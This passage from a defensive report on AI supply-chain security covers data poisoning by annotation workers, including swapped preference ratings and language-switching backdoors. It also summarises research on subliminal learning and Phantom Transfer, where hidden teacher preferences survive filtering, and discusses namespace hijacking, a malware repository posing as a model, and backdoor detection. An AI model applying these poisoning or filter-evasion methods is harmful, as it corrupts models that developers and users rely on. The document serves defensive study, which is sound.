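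An earlier draft, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), required developers to attach the generating model's version and the date to every generated item. The final text drops that rule but requires developers to record the provider, the version, the time and a data identifier when they collect generated data. If that record covers only the collection as a whole and a developer then mixes generated examples with human ones, staff may be unable to tell which items to remove.

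### One example, from worker to developer

A third standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674-2025), applies to organisations that run annotation work, which includes writing model answers and ranking them. Their software must log who did what and when, in enough detail to trace how each item was handled. One person writes an answer and a different person reviews it. An arbitrator settles disagreements, and a supervisor spot-checks everyone's work.

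Suppose item 31,204 in the developer's purchase is a question about removing limescale from a kettle, with a 120-word answer. The vendor hired a subcontractor, and one of the subcontractor's workers wrote the answer.

| Step | What the record contains | Whose word the developer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A worker submits the answer | Account, time and text | The worker's, that she wrote it and that nobody else used her account |
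| A reviewer approves it | Account, time and decision | The subcontractor's, that the reviewer is a different person and read the answer |
| The subcontractor sends the batch | Batch number and a hash of each item | The subcontractor's, that it exported the logs without editing them |
| The vendor merges batches and signs the delivery | Signed manifest and a list of subcontractors | The vendor's, that the list is complete |
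| The developer receives the files | Matching hashes and its own sampling results | Nobody else's |

If the subcontractor calculates the hashes just before it sends the batch, they won't reveal whether an employee changed an answer after the reviewer approved it. The software should therefore hash each answer when the worker submits it and send the hash straight to the vendor or the developer. Any later change would then need an explanation.

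A hash cannot show that the worker wrote the answer herself. Typing records offer some evidence, since 120 words that appear within two seconds were almost certainly pasted. But a worker can get around this check by retyping a chatbot's answer.

Corrections should be checked as carefully as the original answers, because a reviewer can insert poison too. The Standardization Administration of China requires a record of each correction that includes the original and corrected text, the time of each, and the names or ID numbers of both workers. A developer that receives these records can look for a reviewer who keeps replacing good answers with odd ones. The people who verify a batch must come from outside the group that worked on it, which makes collusion harder.

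The draft of the annotation standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), barred anyone from holding more than one role in the same task and let workers open only the data assigned to them. The final text bars people only from both writing and reviewing in the same task, and it does not limit workers to their assigned data. A buyer can put both draft rules in its contract.

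### Why one worker can do more damage than one website

A worker who wrote 1,000 of the purchased examples could poison 90 of them (9%), enough for the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. Unlike someone who posts poisoned comments on websites, he would not have to get past a web filter, guess when a crawler will visit, or hope that the developer keeps the page.

The worker also learns from his instructions what format the developer wants and which requests the model should refuse, so he can write poisoned examples that fit. But the vendor should know who he is and can trace everything he submitted, which makes him easier to catch afterwards than an anonymous commenter.

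A dishonest worker can also poison preference training without writing anything, by marking the worse of two answers as better. The Standardization Administration of China gives an example in which a user planning a trip to Beijing asks about the city. The good answer describes Beijing, and the bad one advises the user to visit Nanjing instead. If a rater swaps the two marks, the pair teaches the model to recommend Nanjing to people who ask about Beijing. A keyword filter would not catch the swap, because the text of the answers is unchanged.

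The same trick works on safety examples. Another pair in the standard contrasts a refusal to help with software piracy with an answer that offers download addresses. A list of banned content can't identify the poisoned version of this pair, because a clean dataset also contains the harmful answer, marked as the bad one.

Many developers train a reward model on ratings to predict what raters would prefer, then use it to grade far more answers than people rated. A few hundred false ratings could therefore affect the grading of answers that no rater saw. How many it would take depends on the behaviour and the training method, and counts from fine-tuning experiments may not apply. Draganov and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues that injects poisoned preference data, and class it with attacks that use openly harmful text. A filter may catch such text, but it would miss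 ratings that were simply swapped.

The best protection is to have several people rate the same pair without seeing each other's marks. Honest raters often disagree about style, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of poisoning. A rater who regularly disagrees with the others on one subject, such as piracy, is more suspicious. Collecting several ratings per pair multiplies the cost, so the developer might do it for every safety pair and only a random share of the rest. For safety examples, the Standardization Administration of China requires at least one reviewer to approve each item, and the organiser must discard the batch if more than 5% fail.

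### Stolen data and altered data

Suppose the vendor tells the developer that an intruder copied files from its storage. This confidentiality breach is serious because the files may contain trade secrets or personal details. But copying a file doesn't change it, so the breach alone is not evidence that anyone poisoned the data. The Standardization Administration of China likewise lists theft, leaks and poisoning as separate risks of annotation work.

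The developer should find out whether the intruder's account could write to the storage, not just read it, and, if so, since when. The developer should then compare the files' hashes with hashes recorded before the intrusion and stored where the intruder could not reach them. If there are no such hashes, the developer should go back to an earlier copy or treat the batch as unvetted.

A thief who alters nothing may still learn enough to plan a later attack, for example by seeing what instructions the workers receive and which phrases are rare in the data. A worker can also poison a batch without taking any files, and a contract that requires notice only of data leaks would not cover this. The notice clause should also mention unauthorised changes, shared or sold worker accounts, and AI-written answers sold as human work.

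Undisclosed AI writing usually results from laziness or fraud rather than poisoning. Still, the developer will have sampled and recorded those answers as human work, and will have trained its own model partly on the output of a model it never vetted.

### How a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data

Developers commonly train models on other models' output because it is cheap and often good. They call the model that supplies the output the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, an effect they called subliminal learning.

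Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the subliminal learning procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student says cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

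A simplified calculation shows how this is possible when teacher and student start out as the same model. Let θ be the weights they share, and suppose that a little extra training has changed the teacher's weights to θ + Δ. For any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is proportional to the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

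Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. So copying the teacher on any input, including lists of numbers, moves the student in the teacher's direction or not at all. The calculation covers only small changes to the weights. It applies loosely to the cat experiment, in which the teacher had an instruction rather than different weights.

Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student models have to start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues saw little transfer between different models, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on small open models, many with 160 million parameters. They compared students of a biased teacher with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model, and counted how many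 of the biased teacher's students chose its favorite animal more often than every control did.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (160 million and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
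| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models occurred in these experiments but was usually tiny. Exceptions included a gain of 61 points between models with different starting weights and data order. A developer can reduce the risk of transfer, but not eliminate it, by using a teacher from another model family.

The training method also affects how well the trait transfers. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. In their experiments, the trait transferred best at an intermediate rank, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, and the trait did transfer. The two groups used very different models, so both results may be right.

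The effect also depends on the prompt. One student of a teacher model that favoured wolves named wolves in 50.4% of answers when its prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training. Without the introduction, the figure was 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on behaviour. This fragility is only partly reassuring for a developer checking a model, because a test with the wrong introduction would miss the trait.

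Tang and colleagues found that a teacher model's bias can pass to another model partly through how often each number occurs in the teacher's lists. They replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's lists with random draws that matched the biased teacher's frequencies. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo models. A developer with lists from an unbiased copy of the teacher could compare the frequencies, but would need to know which model to copy.

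In another common method, the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, so there is no teacher-written text to inspect. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed on more consistently this way and with less training. A few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did. A provenance record that covered only text would include the student's writing but omit the teacher.

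The teacher's answers don't fully show what it will pass on either. When the documents used to bias a teacher stated the preference at the beginning instead of the end, the teacher became about as biased but passed on much less of that bias. Tang and colleagues conclude that the teacher's training data need examining as well as its behaviour.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models can also become more likely to show traits related to the one passed on, so testers should test for more than the trait they suspect. They may also have to check models more than one generation back. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through a series of models, each trained on the output of the one before. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

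### Phantom Transfer

A developer is unlikely to buy lists of numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, first released in February 2026, Draganov and colleagues adapted the idea to ordinary questions and answers, which a developer might well buy. They took requests from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instruction examples, and had a teacher answer them briefly. They also gave the teacher a hidden instruction to love a target, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

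The researchers then removed answers that gave away the target. They used about 100 search patterns per target to find words such as "Parliament". A language model that had been told about the attack then rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded any answer that received even one positive rating. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. For example, one answer gives a temperature as 59°, and another defines an API as "a software intermediary".

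Students trained on these answers named the target when asked for their favourite leader, country or religion. Unlike most number lists, the answers transferred the preference between model families, for example from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In another test, a student based on Qwen3 named Reagan in 96% of answers, one based on Llama 3.1 in 74%, and one based on Gemma 4 in only 6%. After clean training, no answers named him. Open-ended requests transferred the preference best, presumably because they give the teacher more choice of words.

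The table shows how well two of the defences worked on the Gemma data. It gives the share of answers that named the target, first for GPT-4.1 and then for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The comparison was removing a random tenth of the examples.

| Target | Random tenth removed | Judge that knew the attack and target | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% / 66% | 66% / 46% | 44% / 32% |
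| Ronald Reagan | 80% / 78% | 64% / 68% | 60% / 24% |
| Stalin | 33% / 59% | 22% / 55% | 8% / 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% / 36% | 56% / 32% | 44% / 52% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so a difference of ten points may be due to chance. Draganov and colleagues call the effects of even the strongest defences marginal. That seems too pessimistic about paraphrasing, which lowered seven of the eight figures, some by more than half. Still, paraphrasing fell well short of eliminating the poisoning's effect, and it adds a second generating model to the data's history.

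Defenders who knew nothing about the attack did no better. After a judge without that knowledge filtered the data, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 74% of answers. Four methods that look for unusual examples in a mathematical representation of the text also failed. The researchers then trained a classifier on real poisoned answers for all four targets, which no ordinary defender would have. Filtering with it eliminated GPT-4.1 mini's preference for Stalin but not its preferences for the other three targets.

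The group also made a version with a trigger. They had the teacher reword the requests using a pro-Reagan instruction and answer them using a pro-Catholic one, then mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. The student's answers favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan.

In the main experiments, every example in the training set was poisoned. This is closer to tampering with a vendor's generating system than to the work of one dishonest worker. Since the effect depends on the share of poisoned examples, a worker who supplied 2% of the developer's purchase would probably achieve little with this method, and an ordinary backdoor would serve him better.

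### Would a record of the generating model have stopped it?

Subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer give developers a reason to record which model generated their data, because a biased model can generate text that looks harmless. But if a vendor had sold the Phantom Transfer data with the record that GB/T 45652-2025 requires, the record would have correctly listed Google as the provider, Gemma 3 as the model, the date and an identifier for the data. None of this would have looked suspicious, because the teacher was an ordinary model with an extra instruction.

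The record would have to include that instruction. For each generated example, the developer should ask for the full prompt (including any hidden system instruction), the exact model file or service version, the settings that control randomness, and every later filtering or rewriting step. If a rogue employee had added the instruction and the vendor's software logged prompts automatically, an auditor could find it in the log, but a dishonest vendor would leave the instruction out of the record.

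A developer with access to the same model can test the vendor's record of how it generated the answers. The developer generates a few thousand new answers using the recorded prompts and settings, then trains a classifier to tell them from the delivered ones. If the record is accurate and complete, the classifier should do no better than guessing on answers it wasn't trained on.

This may work even though filtering failed. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier to sort answers into five groups, one clean and four poisoned. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is much too weak to judge a single answer, but over 1,000 answers it would mean about 300 correct instead of 200, roughly eight standard deviations above chance. Differences too faint for removing poisoned answers one by one may therefore be enough to reject a whole delivery.

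Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of whole datasets, but did not try this test. Their classifier also had poisoned answers to learn from, while the developer would have only the vendor's delivery and its own new answers. Innocent differences, such as a software update or light editing by the vendor, would also cause false alarms. If the vendor used a commercial service that has since withdrawn the model, the developer couldn't run the test.

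Records of the teacher could also help to find traits that nobody suspects. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) assumes that a teacher's trait affects a student in much the same way whichever of the teacher's datasets the student learns from, while useful skills vary between datasets. A developer could then look for a change that all of the datasets produce, but it would have to know which deliveries came from the same teacher, and vendors may not realise that they buy from the same subcontractor.

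For generated data, the developer's safest choice is to buy only the requests, or write them itself, and generate the answers on its own computers. It then knows the instructions and settings directly and can restrict who changes them. It still depends on the model it downloaded to generate the answers. If someone altered that model before the developer got it, regenerating the answers with the same file would reproduce any trait the alteration introduced, so comparing the new answers with the originals would not reveal the problem.

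## Checking downloaded models, dataset repositories and tools

A developer that checks every document in its corpus may still have used a downloaded model to score crawled pages and select which ones to include. If an attacker has altered that model, the selection will favour the attacker, even though every selected page may be genuine, with a matching hash and an accurate provenance record.

In a simulation by Graf and colleagues, only 5.5% of the pages with a surviving planted comment passed the filters, and an attacker had to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. On these figures, if the only filter were a model with a backdoor that gave a high score to any page containing a certain phrase, an attacker who used that phrase in every comment would need only about 10,000 attempts, because all the pages with a surviving comment would pass.

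Other downloaded components can do similar damage. A backdoor in a downloaded base model may survive later training on clean data, as one did in experiments by Hu and colleagues. A labelling model that ranks answers can swap which answer is marked as better in a few pairs. A loader, the program that reads data or a model from disk, can change documents in memory after their hashes have matched. Any software package that the training code installs can do the same, because it runs with the same permissions.

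### Tracing the filter model back

Scoring millions of pages takes a lot of computation, so suppose the developer chose a quantized copy of the filter model, a smaller and faster version that stores each weight in about 4 bits. A large AI company made the base model, a small company fine-tuned it to grade text, and a volunteer made the quantized copy.

| Link in the chain | What the developer finds | What it can check |
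|---|---|---|
| The 4-bit file it runs | A volunteer's repository | The file's hash and the volunteer's account |
| The company's full-precision model | A link on the volunteer's page | The company's signature, if there is one |
| The company's fine-tuning data | "200,000 graded web pages" | Nothing |
| The base model | A name in the company's model description | The AI company's signature and published test results |
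| The base model's pretraining data | "Publicly available web data" | Nothing |

For both sets of training data, the records go no further than a phrase in a model's description. Nobody has published the data, so the developer can't sample, hash or read it.

The company's signature also leaves a gap between the first two rows, because it covers the company's own files but not the volunteer's copy. An outsider could close that gap by repeating the quantization and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, 2026) measured how often repositories publish enough information to do this. In August 2026 they examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Two contained no model file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything the test required.

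The source material was available for 148 of the 198. No repository described the computer and compiler settings, for which GGUF has no field. The result of zero is therefore partly due to the file format, and it doesn't mean that anyone tampered with the copies.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate the files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published descriptions, they reproduced none of the standard 4-bit files. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly on one type of processor and five on another. For comparison, after a decade of work on the same problem, more than 96% of the packages in the Debian operating system are identical when rebuilt.

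Tampering is hard to detect without an exact match, because untampered copies made on different computers also differ slightly. Liu and Tsai estimate that this variation could hide changes to up to 0.2% of the weights if an attacker spread them evenly, or 14 million weights in a model with 7 billion. Their statistical test did not detect a targeted change to the part of the model that represents words.

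The developer can avoid this particular gap by downloading the company's own files and quantizing them itself.

### Reused names, fake repositories and unsafe files

Software usually requests a model by its account name and model name. On Hugging Face, anyone can register an account name after its owner deletes the account. For *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) searched the models offered by Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and in each catalogue found several whose author no longer had an account. They registered an abandoned name from each catalogue and uploaded a model with hidden code under the old model's name. When the cloud service ran the model, the code gave them access to the machine. They then removed the code.

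A search of GitHub found thousands of projects that requested models under account names anyone could register. Users of some of these projects would have had no warning that the old account was gone, because their downloads still worked. Downloads fail if an author simply deletes an account, but if the author first transfers the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address. An attacker who registers the old name breaks the redirection and receives the requests instead.

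Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily and blocks models whose author has disappeared. When the researchers published their findings that September, they said the underlying risk remained. Pinning an exact version would have stopped the attack, because a pinned request includes a commit identifier that the repository software calculates from the contents. The attacker's new repository could not supply different files under the old identifier.

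Attackers can also create a fake repository without taking over an abandoned name. The security company HiddenLayer discovered one on 7 May 2026, after it had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The repository copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word but told users to run a script. On Windows computers, the script installed a program that stole passwords, login sessions and other credentials.

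The repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the accounts that liked it had usernames that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account that contained a nearly identical script, all uploaded on 24 April.

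The attack stole data rather than poisoning it, but a thief with a developer's credentials could log in and alter training data that had already passed every check. Comparing hashes would not have helped, because users received exactly the file the attacker published. A user who followed the link on OpenAI's own website would have reached the real model. Testing the script on an isolated computer might not have exposed the attack, because it failed silently on Linux and Mac computers and the data-stealing program checked whether it was running in a test environment. A log of network traffic would have revealed more, because the script fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site.

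Unsafe models also stay in use after they have been flagged. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026, for example because their files could run code when opened. They found 3,757 of these models (22.1%) named in the code of 5,040 GitHub projects. One flagged sentiment classifier had more than 655,000 downloads. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of those had switched to a safer file format.

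These figures somewhat overstate the danger. A flag does not prove that a model is malicious, and a model's name in a project's code does not show that anyone ran it. Hugging Face uses the most-mentioned flagged model for software tests. More worryingly, Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files for recurring patterns and found none in which the code checked where a model came from. Some organisations may check this elsewhere, for instance on an internal server from which their programs download models.

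Hugging Face displays warnings from security scanners, but a program that fetches a model by name doesn't check them. A rule against file formats that can run code would have blocked many of the flagged models whether or not anyone noticed the warnings.

### Admitting a downloaded model

A developer can guard against these failures by taking every downloaded model through the same steps.

1. Confirm the publisher's account. Staff should reach the repository through a link on the publisher's own website, not through a search or a list of popular models. They should also check whether the account is newer than the model it claims to have published.
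2. Pin the exact version. Staff save the commit identifier, copy the files to the developer's own storage, and make all training code load them from there.
3. Verify the hash and the signature. The software should do this after the download and again just before it loads the model, since someone could replace the stored copy in the meantime.
4. Choose a file format that cannot run code, and read any code that comes with the model.
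5. Record the model's parents and training data, as far as anyone can establish them.
6. Test the model on a computer with no credentials and no access to other systems, and log every connection it tries to make.

The fourth step needs explaining because people often don't realize that a model file can contain commands as well as numbers. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several common ways of saving a model that let an attacker hide commands that run as soon as someone opens the file. They include pickle, a general Python format, and PyTorch's standard save function, which uses pickle. Safetensors was designed to hold only numbers and descriptions of them, so opening a Safetensors file should not run any commands.

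Some models also need their author's Python code because standard software doesn't support their new design. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, analysed about 45,000 repositories with such code on five model-sharing sites. A user typically permits the code by switching on the trust_remote_code setting, after which it can do anything the user's own programs can. A safetensors file doesn't prevent this. If the developer needs the model, it should review the code once and keep that version, so that later changes in the repository can't reach its computers.

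For the fifth step, the developer can use a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a system. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* says a bill of materials for machine learning catalogues models, datasets, parameters and training settings. The filter model's entry would contain the five links in the table above, with a hash for each file the developer has seen. Staff should write "unknown" beside the two training datasets, because someone who later finds an empty field may assume the information exists elsewhere.

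The parent model a publisher names also needs checking, because a publisher can name a respected base model it never used. Many publishers name no parent at all. Only 22.2% of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied declared one, although some of the others may not have had a parent.

### How model signing works

*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that a participant at an industry meeting in September 2024 described verifying that a downloaded model came from its claimed author as an open problem. Better tools have appeared since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common signature format that works with models of any type or size.

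The small company would sign its text-grading model much as a supplier signs a data delivery, by signing a manifest of file hashes. The manifest covers the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Its layout is fixed, so the same list always produces the same bytes. The company's software saves the signature and manifest in a separate file without changing the model files.

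The developer first checks who signed the manifest and whether its own rules accept that signer for this model. It then verifies the signature and the file hashes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), also puts the identity check first. This order makes sense because anyone can sign a file. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have added a valid signature of their own.

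A publisher that keeps one private key for years may lose it or have it stolen. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, removes the need for a long-lived key. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, the publisher logs in through an existing account, and the service ties the signature to that login and records both in a public log. In the model-signing tool that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced, a developer checking a signature has to state which login it expects and which company vouches for that login. A thief who takes over the publisher's account can still sign as the publisher, but the publisher could discover this by watching the log for signatures it didn't make.

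A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) considers publishers who sign a model's weights but not its templates, the files that arrange a user's request before the model receives it. An attacker can then change a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it each time the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open model-sharing sites rarely sign all of it.

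CoSAI recommends signing models as early as possible. If a company signs only at publication, an insider could alter the weights after training, and the company would sign the altered version. CoSAI also considers a second signature at publication worthwhile.

### Recording how a model was made

The company's signature shows which files the company approved but not how it produced them. A build attestation is a signed statement that identifies the production process, its inputs and the resulting file. Google (2023) proposed writing these statements for models with SLSA, a specification that software makers already used to describe how they build programs.

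For the filter model, the company's training system would write the first attestation automatically. This attestation would give the hashes of the base model, the fine-tuning data and the finished model, along with the version of the training code. The system would sign it with a key that employees can't use, so nobody could secretly substitute a different record. The volunteer's quantizing program would write a second attestation linking the finished model to the 4-bit copy. The developer could then trace the file it runs back to the base model by matching hashes.

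If a company keeps a dataset of 200,000 graded pages private, a developer can't inspect the pages and can use their hash only to check whether another model used exactly the same dataset. That check is useful after someone reports poison in the dataset, but it doesn't help to find the poison.

An attestation can also be false, because a dishonest company could give its training system one dataset to record and another to train on. CoSAI accepts this limit and relies on buyers to decide whose statements to believe and to stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied. Repeating the work would be stronger evidence, and quantization takes little enough computation to repeat. But retraining a large model to check one supplier's statement would cost far too much, and small numerical differences between computers would probably prevent an exact match anyway.

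*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that current methods cannot efficiently create a cryptographic link between attestations about training data and the resulting model. Evidence of a model's provenance is therefore weakest at the stage where data poisoning happens.

### Finding a backdoor in a correctly signed model

A downloaded model can be poisoned even if the company that made it is honest, its attestation is accurate and every hash matches. If a contractor gave high grades to a few hundred worthless pages that contained a certain phrase, the company may have trained a backdoor into the model without knowing it. The signature would still correctly identify the company as the maker, so the developer can only find the backdoor by examining the model itself.

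In 2020, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in finished models when the tester can't see the training data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has a reference set of other models for comparison. In large, complex models, the trace of a backdoor becomes too faint for this method to detect.

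Trigger inversion starts with a misbehaviour and searches for the input that causes it. For an image classifier, the software might adjust a small patch until the model labels almost any picture with the patch added as "cat". If an unusually small patch is enough, the model may have a backdoor. The method needs far more computing power than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models got larger.

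Methods that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams had to work hard to adapt them. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem and say the traditional methods are computationally infeasible for them. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ sequences of only five tokens, and a trigger can also be an abstract idea or something earlier in the conversation.

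A detector may also find a weakness that nobody planted. Models learn misleading shortcuts from clean data, such as associating cows with grass, and attackers can sometimes exploit these as they would a backdoor. This makes it hard to prove that a supplier did anything wrong, but a developer choosing a filter model has good reason to reject one with such a weakness either way. The developer should not count on repairing the model. According to Reese and colleagues, attempts to remove a backdoor can reduce the threat, but the defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

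The filter model should be easier to test than a chatbot because it returns a single score. The developer could take a thousand pages with low scores, insert short phrases from high-scoring pages, and look for any phrase that raises nearly all the scores. This would catch a trigger only if it was among the inserted phrases. The developer could also score a sample of pages with an unrelated model and have staff read the pages where the two models disagree most. Neither test would suit the model's other use, writing training examples, because a hidden preference may leave no visible sign in the text.

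The developer should run these tests on the exact file it intends to use. Liu and Tsai cite an attack in which the publisher designs the full-precision weights so that the model misbehaves after it is quantized in good faith. Tests of the full-precision model could miss the problem.

### Protecting the checks themselves

Every check depends on programs, keys and lists that an attacker could target. An attacker can also disguise malicious code as a check. In the fake Privacy Filter's script, the function that fetched and ran the malicious commands had a name suggesting that it verified a checksum, a number used to detect altered files.

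| What the developer relies on | What an attacker could do with it | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The download program | Report that altered files match their hashes | Recalculate the hashes with a different program on another machine |
| The key that signs approvals | Approve any file | Keep the key in a hardware device and require signatures from two people |
| The provider list | Add a source, or reduce the checks on one | Require two approvals for each change and keep a history that neither person can edit |
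| The malware scanner | Pass a malicious file, or take over the scanner when it opens one | Run scanners from two makers on an isolated machine |

A second check helps only if it can fail separately from the first. Two hash programs on one server have the same administrator, who could alter both. Two filter models fine-tuned from the same base model may have the same backdoor, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the data is clean. Popular tools create the same problem for many developers at once. An altered version of the image-download program img2dataset, for example, could have affected most of the downloads that Carlini and colleagues logged.

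The developer also needs to decide in advance what happens when a check can't run. If its software admits files whenever the signing service is offline, an attacker who can cause an outage can get past the signature check. Holding the files until the service returns is safer. But staff with a deadline will look for a way around a blocked download, so the developer should have a procedure for recording who approved each exception and setting a date for the missing check.

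### What NIST and the UK code ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. The taxonomy mainly defines and classifies attacks, and it suggests defences without requiring them. NIST's suggestions for poisoned data and models include publishing hashes so that users can verify their downloads, and designing applications on the assumption that their models may be untrustworthy. NIST doesn't specify how many checks are enough for a particular use, so developers must judge this by the damage a poisoned model could do.

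The UK government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, also from 2025, is voluntary but more specific. Under it, developers should follow secure supply-chain processes and publish hashes for the model components they release. Organisations that use a poorly documented or secured model should be able to justify the choice in writing, and should evaluate released models themselves before using them.

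The guide by Sotiropoulos, which the government commissioned to explain the code, leaves many decisions to the organisation. "Regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk, and an organisation may use methods that the guide doesn't mention. The guide leaves standards bodies and the certification industry to work out how to verify compliance.

The written justification is probably the most useful of these requests in the example, because the developer would have to explain why it runs a volunteer's copy whose origin it can't confirm. Cost would be a weak reason, since the developer could quantize the company's signed files itself. The missing training data would be harder to justify, and the developer might have to admit that it found no filter model with better records.

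## Using source records to limit, find and undo damage

Some poisoned data may get past every check described so far. A developer that has recorded where each item came from can still limit how much any one source affects the model. If a fault appears later, the same records help the developer find and remove the data a source supplied.

### Training with and without each source

An attacker can usually compromise only some sources, so poisoned items tend to share an origin. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, use this pattern to look for poison before a model is deployed. They group the training data by one recorded feature, such as the device or user account that produced each item. For each group, they train one model on all the data and one without that group, then test both on trusted examples. If the model without the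 group performs better, they remove the group before testing the next.

Testing a whole group of examples together makes poison easier to notice than testing them one at a time, and it takes fewer training runs. The developer's 50,000 purchased examples were written by fifty workers, so testing them by worker would take about 51 runs instead of about 50,000.

A second version of the method needs no trusted examples. The developer puts half of each group into a training set and half into a test set, and removes a group from both when judging it. Baracaldo and colleagues use a small simulation to show why the group must be removed from both. When they removed the poison only from the training set, measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the test set still counted the poisoned answers as correct. When they removed it from both sets, accuracy rose to 93%. This simulation is their only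 test of the second version.

The first version was tested on simulated networks of devices. In one experiment, two compromised devices supplied 200 of 1,000 training points, which lowered accuracy by about 20% without a defense. The method began to help with 120 trusted points, and with 280 it did nearly as well as removing exactly the poisoned points.

Filtering could also lower accuracy. In a test with 50 data points per device and 10% of devices compromised, the model trained on filtered data was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 85.8% for a model trained on everything, probably because the method dropped uncompromised devices. With 30% of devices compromised, filtering raised accuracy from 50.2% to 73.0%.

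Baracaldo and colleagues assume that the attacker wants to make the model less accurate overall. Their test can miss a backdoor, which hardly affects prompts without the trigger. Suppose one worker's 1,000 examples include 90 that teach the model to answer in German whenever a prompt contains a certain product code. The code doesn't appear in the trusted examples, so the models trained with and without his work get about the same score. His other 910 answers may improve the model slightly, and the developer would then keep all of his work.

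Sources that cooperate can also avoid detection. If two workers submit the same poisoned data, removing one worker's data leaves the other's in place, so the score may not change. The researchers left collusion to future work.

### Learning from several sources when some are corrupt

Instead of keeping or dropping a source, a developer can give it less weight. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, do this by comparing each source with a small trusted set. They define the discrepancy between the two as the largest gap in error that any model of the chosen type could show between them:

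dᵢ = maxₕ |errorᵢ(h) − error_T(h)|

Here h is a model, i is the source and T is the trusted set. They then choose weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and make the following sum as small as possible, where mᵢ is the number of items from source i:

Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

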